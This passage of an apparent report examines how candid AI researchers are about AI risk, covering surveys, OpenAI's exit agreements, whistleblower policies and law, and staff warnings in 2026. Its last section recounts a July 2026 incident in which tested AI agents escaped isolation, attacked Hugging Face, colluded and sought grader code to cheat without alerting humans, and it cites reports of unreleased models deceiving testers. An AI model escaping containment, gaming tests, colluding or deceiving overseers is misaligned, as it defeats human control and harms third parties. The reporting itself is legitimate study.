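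Dietterich's refusal also shows how the wording could affect who responds. If sceptics stop when they see questions about extinction, the people who remain will be more worried on average. The same article quotes Margaret Mitchell, who was at Hugging Face by then, after Google had fired her from its ethics team. She had ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers' requests for more work, and she suspected that busy senior people would be missing and junior ones overrepresented. In 2023, however, seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were, so too many junior researchers in the sample would probably not have changed that result much.

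### What researchers worry about without a prompt

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers which one thing about AI worried them most. They left the question open to avoid suggesting an answer, and coded the replies by hand. Only 3% of the replies named existential risk. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%) were all more common, and no single worry dominated. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, so it too predates the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

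O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to the attention that the media and policymakers give to extinction. They criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, which they think hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Of their own respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or matched its risks, compared with 57% of the British public.

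The 3% and AI Impacts' median of 10% can both be right, because many researchers take extinction seriously when asked about it but few think of it first. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance but sees fake videos of politicians every week may name misinformation as her biggest worry. The same pattern appears in AI Impacts' results, where 83% of respondents in 2024 had substantial or extreme concern about false information and fewer than half were that concerned about a catastrophe from a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

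The 3% may also be somewhat low because of how the answers were coded. O'Donovan and colleagues put another 4% in a separate category for alignment and control (keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control). Some people in that category may have been thinking of catastrophe and others of a chatbot that ignores instructions. Even if all of them feared extinction, the total would be at most about 7%.

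O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is larger than any of AI Impacts', but non-response may be a bigger problem for it. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive, and offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Only 5.3% finished it, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. About three quarters of them worked at universities or research organisations, so this survey too provides little evidence about the leading AI companies.

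O'Donovan and colleagues have results from only one year, so they can't show a trend. But an open question would be a good test of an incident's effect. After an attack by AI agents, a researcher might raise her estimate of the probability of extinction from 5% to 10% because newspapers keep mentioning it. If the share of researchers who name loss of control unprompted rose from 4% to 15%, it would be harder to attribute the rise to the question.

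### Laboratory researchers and academics

Interviews can reach some of the people the surveys miss. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviews covered AI systems that do AI research, and whether they could cause an intelligence explosion, in which such systems improve themselves faster and faster without human help.

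Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical than laboratory researchers that explosive growth would follow. Laboratory researchers may have been less sceptical because they had seen what unreleased systems could do. But people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to take a job at a frontier laboratory, and those who work there have money and reputation invested in rapid progress. Interviewing the same people before and after they joined a laboratory would help separate these explanations.

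The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be compared with the percentages from the surveys. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom were found through their writing on self-improving AI or their attendance at related workshops. Ten of the 25 came through personal recommendations or contacts from a training programme in AI safety. People who had never thought about automated research were unlikely to be invited, and any invitees who found the idea silly had little reason to accept.

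The coding is a smaller problem. Field read the transcripts and identified the themes himself, but he and his colleagues used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants into categories, such as those who expected companies to release research-capable systems and those who didn't. Claude worked from anonymised transcripts and could answer "unsure". A second coder, as with the impact statements, would show how often Claude misread someone. In a group of 25, two or three errors could noticeably change the apparent gap between academics and laboratory staff.

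Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly withhold systems with advanced coding or research skills from outsiders. If they are right, academics will know less and less about the newest systems, and the two groups' opinions could diverge further even if everyone reasons well from what they know. Surveys of conference authors would then increasingly measure the beliefs of people who have not seen those systems.

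### What researchers think their colleagues believe

None of these studies shows whether researchers know how many of their colleagues share their fears, or whether they stay quiet because they wrongly believe that few do, which is known as pluralistic ignorance. One survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, directly measured how well researchers know one another's opinions. Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues ran it in 2022, before ChatGPT, among researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of contentious statements and how many of their colleagues they thought would agree.

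The gap between researchers' average guess of how many colleagues hold a view and the true figure shows how badly researchers misjudge their colleagues' views. For example, if 36% of researchers thought an AI catastrophe plausible but the average guess was 15%, a worried researcher who made the average guess would think that less than half the true number of colleagues agreed with her.

The 15% in the example is invented, but the 36% comes from the Metasurvey. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of its respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The sample was small (327 people, or 5% of the 6,323 Michael and colleagues wanted to reach), so worried researchers may have been overrepresented. Still, the result is further evidence that fear of catastrophe was fairly common among researchers before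 the public heard much about the risk.

Respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues believed that making models bigger could solve the field's practical problems, and how many thought benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, were useful. The misjudgements that Michael and colleagues emphasised were about methods, so they don't prove that researchers were equally wrong about one another's fears.

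The open letters of 2023 may have made researchers less likely to underestimate how many of their colleagues were worried about AI, because the signatories expressed their worry in public. The letters could also have led researchers to overestimate that number, if they assumed that everyone who signed the pause letter was afraid of extinction. A survey could ask researchers to guess their colleagues' answers to AI Impacts' extinction question, and comparing the guesses with the actual results would show which error is now more common.

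## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter, 2024

Some researchers also had a financial reason to keep quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Less than three weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. By then OpenAI had released most former staff from the promise, but two of the former OpenAI employees who signed the letter still withheld their names.

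### What departing staff had to sign

Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted the main passage of Vox's first report on 17 May. The exit agreement barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or even admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Vox thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

Vested equity is the stake in a company that an employee has already earned by working there. According to Business Insider, equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, and employees accept lower salaries in exchange. In an ordinary severance deal, a company offers extra money for a promise of silence, and an employee who refuses keeps what she has. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay for past work. A Californian employment lawyer told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual".

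The threat appeared in the termination papers. A letter, which the blogger Hasnain quotes from Vox's second report, told employees with vested units, OpenAI's form of equity, that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep those units. The release waived legal claims against OpenAI and included the promise not to criticise it. The same report, reposted by North County Cruisers, describes two cases in which OpenAI gave people only seven days to sign.

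Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left without signing the company's exit agreement. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders who raise concerns, estimates that he risked about $2 million in equity, or 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement, in which he said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. But a threat can silence people without being carried out, because the company has no reason to punish those who obey.

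Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month before. Vox then found Kwon's signature on a termination letter and Altman's on incorporation documents from April 2023. The signatures show that the two men approved the documents, but not that they read every clause. According to Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, accused Altman in an April 2025 court filing of directly lying to employees about how much he had known. By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor, and the filing was part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so he wasn't a neutral witness.

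The reports came out during a wave of departures. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* lists Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike among those who left. Leike co-led the superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dissolved the team. Sutskever had sat on the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, though Altman returned within days. Several safety researchers were leaving just when outsiders most wanted to know what they thought.

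Some staff at AI companies were worried about safety before the exit agreements became public, so the agreements can't have created all the worry that people voiced in June. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government on safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. The report's co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

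### What OpenAI released people from

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was releasing "a majority" of them from the agreements. AIWI adds that OpenAI dropped the clauses from future contracts, but that the release excluded mutual agreements, in which each side promises not to criticise the other. Outsiders can't easily count the people who remained bound, because the original terms prohibited them from admitting they had an agreement.

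The release let former researchers criticise OpenAI, but confidentiality agreements could still stop them from disclosing company secrets, such as test results that had prompted their criticism.

Anthropic had also used such clauses in severance agreements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the company publicly gave up using them in July 2024 and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

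That month OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. On 1 August Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be stifling these disclosures. AIWI reports that nobody has disclosed whether the SEC acted.

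### The letter's demands and signatories

The 13 employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 4 June. They argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than outsiders do and have weak duties to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't solve the problem, in their view, because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

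1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
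4. They would not retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had largely conceded the first demand by the time the letter appeared. The fourth demand went much further, because it would have protected people who revealed confidential facts as well as those who gave opinions. The signatories accepted that staff should try an adequate anonymous process first, but wanted them to be free to go public until one existed.

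| Signatories | Named | Anonymous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 6 | 13 |

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. Nobody signed as a current Anthropic employee. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter but were not among its 13 signatories.

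The letter's signatories were more willing to criticise than to disclose. They named broad dangers, such as misinformation and loss of control of AI systems, but revealed no specific hidden failure. Kokotajlo was blunter in the *New York Times*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first. This criticism also disclosed none of the company's secrets.

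### What the share of named signatures measures

Only one of the five current employees who signed the letter gave a name, compared with six of the eight former employees. Among the OpenAI signatories, none of the four current employees and five of the seven former employees were named. If those five names had been distributed at random among the 11 OpenAI signatories, the chance of all five belonging to former employees would have been 1 in 22, so the difference is probably not just luck.

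All 13 signatories were concerned enough to sign, so differences in concern can't easily explain who gave their name. The share of current employees who sign by name rather than anonymously is thus a rough measure of candour. If it rose from one letter to the next, people might be feeling safer. The exit agreements can't directly explain why the four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, since they hadn't left. They may have feared losing their jobs, their future equity or their managers' goodwill.

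The share can also change for other reasons, because it leaves out people who are too frightened to sign at all. Suppose a company has ten worried employees, of whom one signs by name, four sign anonymously and five don't sign. The named share is 20%. If the four anonymous signatories stop trusting the organisers to protect them and don't sign the next letter, the named share rises to 100%, even though nobody else has acted differently.

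Organisers can produce the same result by not offering anonymity. The named share of current staff also rises when an anonymous signatory resigns and then signs as a former employee, because that person is no longer counted among current staff. The target of the letter matters too. Nanda signed when the scandal was about another company, which may have made signing easier for him than for anyone at OpenAI, but one person is too few to tell.

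With five current employees, one person's decision changes the share by 20 percentage points. It would be better to invite every researcher at several laboratories, offer the same choices each time and count those who decline. Any comparison with the employee letter that followed the Hugging Face attack in 2026 has to allow for differences in who was invited and whether they could sign anonymously.

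### Company policies on raising concerns

OpenAI (2026) dates its anonymous reporting channel, the Integrity Line, to April 2024, two months before four of its employees signed the letter asking for a verifiably anonymous process. These employees may not have known about the line, may not have trusted it, or may have wanted one that led outside the company.

In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which made reporting suspected misconduct a duty (OpenAI, 2024). Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, whose job is to defend the company, and that OpenAI could dismiss most staff at will. An employee might reasonably have worried that either fact would work against her if she reported a concern.

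The version OpenAI (2026) published in January 2026 is much longer and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Examples include gaps in testing before a launch and breaches of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Staff may report to authorities without telling OpenAI first.

OpenAI handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. It investigates misconduct reports and aims to acknowledge them within two business days. For a safety concern, its compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. It also lists leaks to the media among the misconduct it wants staff to report.

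The policy therefore meets the signatories' demands only in part. OpenAI now has an anonymous line, but its own staff run it, and users have to trust the company's promise that it can't identify them. The policy doesn't include the independent organisation in the second demand. Protection for going public appears only in an appendix on EU law, under which an employee may be protected if earlier reports brought no timely action, if the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or if she reasonably believes that telling an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

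In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judges that OpenAI had wholly or partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had sent OpenAI the recommendations, but OpenAI said it was already revising the policy, so AIWI may have had little influence on the improvements. AIWI also warns that internal policies generally don't give employees rights they can enforce in court.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its main set of safety commitments. Reports go to the executive in charge of the RSP, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with acting without pressure from scandal or regulators. The claim about regulators is doubtful, because California had passed a law with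 whistleblower protections three months earlier.

AIWI's count of published policies among six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) rose from one in July 2025 to two in December, if Anthropic's partial policy counts. In a Future of Life Institute survey from before Anthropic published its policy, at least two companies said they had a policy but kept it private (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The count therefore measures openness about policies, and a company outside it may still have good rules. AIWI also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what they do about them and how often staff complain of retaliation. None of the six did so when AIWI launched its campaign.

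At least one company objected to the campaign. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

### What became law

In the United States, no federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Separate laws protect workers in particular industries, such as railways. Even where a law exists, it may not protect someone who reports a problem only to their employer. AIWI cites a Supreme Court ruling that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC.

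California adopted the first US state protections specifically for AI whistleblowers in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. He had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the act or specific, substantial dangers to the public. According to Transformer, it covers fewer employees than SB 1047 would have and sets a stricter standard for protected disclosures. It would probably give little protection to a researcher who thinks her company is generally moving too fast.

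AIWI also lists procedures that SB 53 requires companies to follow, including monthly updates to whistleblowers and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI's 2026 policy contains no explicit commitment to either, though the company may do both in practice.

AI companies have not consistently supported laws containing whistleblower protections. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others lobbied against such laws because they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

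The EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, this protection extends to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. The EU opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. Its code of practice for AI developers lists informing workers each year of the company's whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture.

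Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to protect current and former employees and contractors who report AI security flaws or violations. Under the bill, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger could count as a violation, even if the danger itself breaks no law. Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) listed it as still pending on 5 November.

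Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on another federal proposal, a package of House bills that would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The part on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a committee hearing in September. Saxena describes its duties as publishing information, planning for severe risks, reporting incidents and accepting outside review. None of these duties protects employees, so it is unclear whether the employee protections in California's SB 53 would survive.

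### Whether insiders know and trust the channels

Protection makes people more willing to speak only if they know about it and believe in it. In *AI Companies*, AIWI reports that a large share of the current and former insiders it interviewed didn't know or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected to face subtle consequences for using them, rather than dismissal, and a ban on firing whistleblowers would do little to prevent those.

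AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or how large the "large share" was. It also campaigns for better channels, and insiders who distrust their employer may be more likely to talk to such a group. The quotations are good evidence that the fear exists, but they don't show how common it is.

A larger survey by AIWI and Coventry University was still open in June 2026. AIWI invites employees of six companies to answer anonymously about their awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up and the channels available. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, which should reassure frightened people but will make it hard to compare companies or calculate response rates. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, yet also says it will check metadata on how people complete the survey to detect impostors. This contradiction might deter cautious employees from responding.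 Without similar answers from before May 2024, the results also can't show whether the scandal changed anyone's trust.

Some distrust of internal reporting may be well founded. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme in which 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had first reported internally. But most whistleblowers report internally first, including about 75% of those who received SEC awards, so the danger is smaller than it seems from the 95% figure alone.

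### An account of coached answers

Employers can also limit candour without a contract. In an online forum comment, someone who says they joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 writes that staff guided researchers to answer questions about existential risk by dismissing such talk as science-fiction alarmism, saying that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and steering the conversation towards benefits in areas such as health and climate. The commenter says that if a request to speak publicly seemed likely to cause controversy, the team refused it, edited the content or trained the researcher.

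The former employee says it took months of argument inside the company before staff became less active in discouraging people from acknowledging the risk. The resistance came from middle managers in charge of communications, not from senior leadership. Conditions then kept improving as supporting safety work became good for a person's standing.

This is the unverified recollection of one person, who wanted the change. If it is accurate, researchers' public dismissals of existential risk in those years are poor evidence of what they believed. Their later openness may also have been partly a response to new instructions or rewards. Dated training materials would be the best check on the account, if DeepMind has kept them.

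## What researchers said after the Hugging Face attack, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the environments meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. (Agents are AI systems that can pursue a task for a long time without supervision.) OpenAI invited two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* adds that most of the attackers were trying to get the source code of the software that would grade them, although they had already found a way to cheat on the test. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. Agents also compromised part of OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI has said little about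 this.

In the four months after the attack, many AI lab employees warned bluntly and publicly about their own technology. They had also been watching AI improve very quickly, so the attack is only one possible reason for the warnings.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary (Fortune, 2026), but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the initiative (Allwork.Space, 2026).

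In *Pacing the Frontier*, GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories that day. The list had 867 names and 267 anonymous entries.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share who signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | About a quarter |
| OpenAI | 330 | Just under a fifth |
| Google | 191 | About a third |
| Meta | 62 | About a fifth |
| Others | 18 | A few people |
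| All | 1,134 | 24% |

The total reached 1,273 by 30 July, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and later passed 1,300. The counts don't show where support was most common, because Google employs far more people than Anthropic.

Over three quarters of the signatories gave their names. Only one of the five current employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 had done so. An early 2026 letter about military uses of AI is a closer comparison. Engadget counted more than 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google staff and the rest from OpenAI, and about half the signatories gave their names. In July, about two thirds of Google's signatories gave theirs.

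Signing the July letter was much safer than signing the military letter, which may explain some of the apparent rapid gain in candour. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the July letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An OpenAI engineer who signed was therefore publicly agreeing with her employer. The signatories of the military letter were opposing an arrangement that their own companies were reportedly negotiating, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

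Company endorsement may also explain why Google's staff were more likely than OpenAI's or Anthropic's to stay anonymous in July. Meta's staff don't fit that pattern, but only 62 of them signed.

Seventy signatories added public comments, but only one mentioned Hugging Face. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, called the attack "a clear and undeniable warning sign". Most of the others wrote about the speed of progress, competition between companies, or AI that does AI research. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on capability tests for three years at Google, called the recent pace a shock. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that models were doing more of the work every month.

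The comments may understate the attack's effect, because the letter was about automated research and OpenAI's staff may not have wanted to dwell on their employer's failure. But the letter's central request was older than the attack. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that Anthropic had called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development.

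The Decoder pointed out that the signatories also differed widely in how worried they were. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal". The blogger thezvi welcomed the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and took hope from the evidence that it could win so much support. The letter made a modest request, so support for it doesn't show how many signatories feared extinction.

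Some signed partly to overcome pluralistic ignorance by letting others know what they thought. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once staff at every laboratory, in China and the United States, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. The organisers of the military letter had reasoned the same way, writing that the government's pressure would work only "if none of us know where the others stand".

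An online proposal from May, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, recommended asking researchers under what circumstances they would act on their concerns, then inviting them to sign a conditional pledge to slow capabilities research at some personal sacrifice. In Kuran's terms, such a survey would measure each person's threshold for acting. Running it in May and again in August would have shown whether the attack lowered those thresholds.

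### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Laboratory staff had issued warnings before the attack. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter saying "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans. Another Anthropic researcher told the *New Yorker* that he often wondered if "maybe we should just stop", a remark quoted by Tech Brew (2026).

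In an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, in Bloomberg, described him as a little-known, rank-and-file employee and reported that his posts had more than 100 million views.

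Coxon also said, according to TheWrap (2026), that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He thought present models posed little risk, but feared a much more capable system that might emerge once AI began improving itself. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making such a system safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that many developers desperately wanted to slow down and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

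In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that people still working at Anthropic endorsed the warning under their own names. Several researchers had already resigned from AI companies with similar warnings, mostly directed at OpenAI, but Nolan describes the support from current staff as new.

The message surprised few people inside the companies. Reporters for *The New York Times* spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Their report, republished by The Irish Times, quotes an Anthropic employee who wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added, "It's just public-facing now." That week Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would "kill us all".

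Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 as a student in 2019, now ran the US branch of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation. He told the newspaper that people had long avoided speaking too publicly for fear of seeming alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break". His lobbying gave him an interest in saying so, but his account matches the group chat.

Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Steele and Kirsch had all signed the July letter by name, so they were already concerned enough to ask for a way to slow AI development. In September they went further, and several of them wrote of human extinction. New speakers can't explain this change, since the same five people spoke both times. Their fear may have grown, however, because investigators had meanwhile found that the attack was larger and more serious than OpenAI first reported.

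### Organising, testimony and leaks

Nine people told the *New York Times* that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met privately after the attack to discuss what to do, and that many agreed AI was developing too fast. After Coxon resigned, some workers urged their top executives to pause, according to six people. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

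Some employees joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed and the safety chats they had joined. Each new signature is weaker evidence of a person's conviction if colleagues sign routinely. Asking an executive to pause development is better evidence, because it is harder to do without thinking and the executive can hold it against the employee.

On 3 October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit. Like the five who spoke up in September, he had signed the July letter. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and overseen the reports for 12 releases, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. He argued that OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then strengthening the safeguards made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures were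 growing as models became more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

Robinson described the problem as cultural. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. MK, a Russian newspaper drawing on the *Guardian*, reports that he considered incidents such as the Hugging Face attack typical of the industry, given how fast people work. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

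A reader could test candour unusually directly by comparing the criticisms in his essay with the 12 reports and looking for doubts that he held but OpenAI did not publish. The reader would also need to establish when he began to have those doubts, since he might have changed his mind after the last report.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the time of Robinson's essay, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. If so, OpenAI punished them for disclosure, not criticism. But like Mitchell's firing at Google, the dismissals could still have made colleagues more cautious about both.

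Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees of AI companies. The first 12 it published were with people who had worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss.

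Palisade acknowledged that its sample was unrepresentative because it found people through its own contacts, those who agreed to take part were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams were overrepresented. It also said that it broadly agreed with Coxon. At least one interviewee had spoken out before, since Nanda signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024. The interviews are good evidence of how particular researchers reason about staying or leaving, but they can't show how common these opinions are, or that they became more common after July.

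*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They described a debate about unreleased models that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed could be released safely. According to the sources, these models had become difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even if doing so harmed its own interests.

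The sources included people outside the two companies, and Mills doesn't say what share of the staff "many employees" represents. Still, the sources told her how secret systems behaved, whereas the researchers who posted in September had mostly given opinions. Hubinger could publish his estimate under his own name, but an engineer who described how an unreleased model had deceived its testers would be revealing confidential information. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter made the same distinction in 2024.

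The accounts also differ about executives. Marks wrote that senior employees were generally the most concerned, while several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Both may be right, since a senior researcher may not be an executive, and an executive can fear a catastrophe and still underestimate a fault in the next model.

### Did researchers change their minds or only their words?

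The group-chat remark is the best evidence for changed candour. If Anthropic's staff had "all been saying" what Coxon posted, outsiders learned in September what insiders already knew. Coxon's account of what executives say in private supports the same conclusion. But by "all", the employee may have meant only the members of the chat, and people who share a group chat about safety probably agree with each other more than the rest of the company does.

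Some researchers did learn from the attack. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had been thinking about such dangers for years, but the agents' cooperation still surprised him. He told NPR that he would have expected them to be more selfish and to report one another. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September, wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI irreversibly in the very near term. The word "now" suggests that he had changed his mind, but he attributed the risk to rapidly growing capabilities, and Ghaffary doesn't report that he mentioned the attack.

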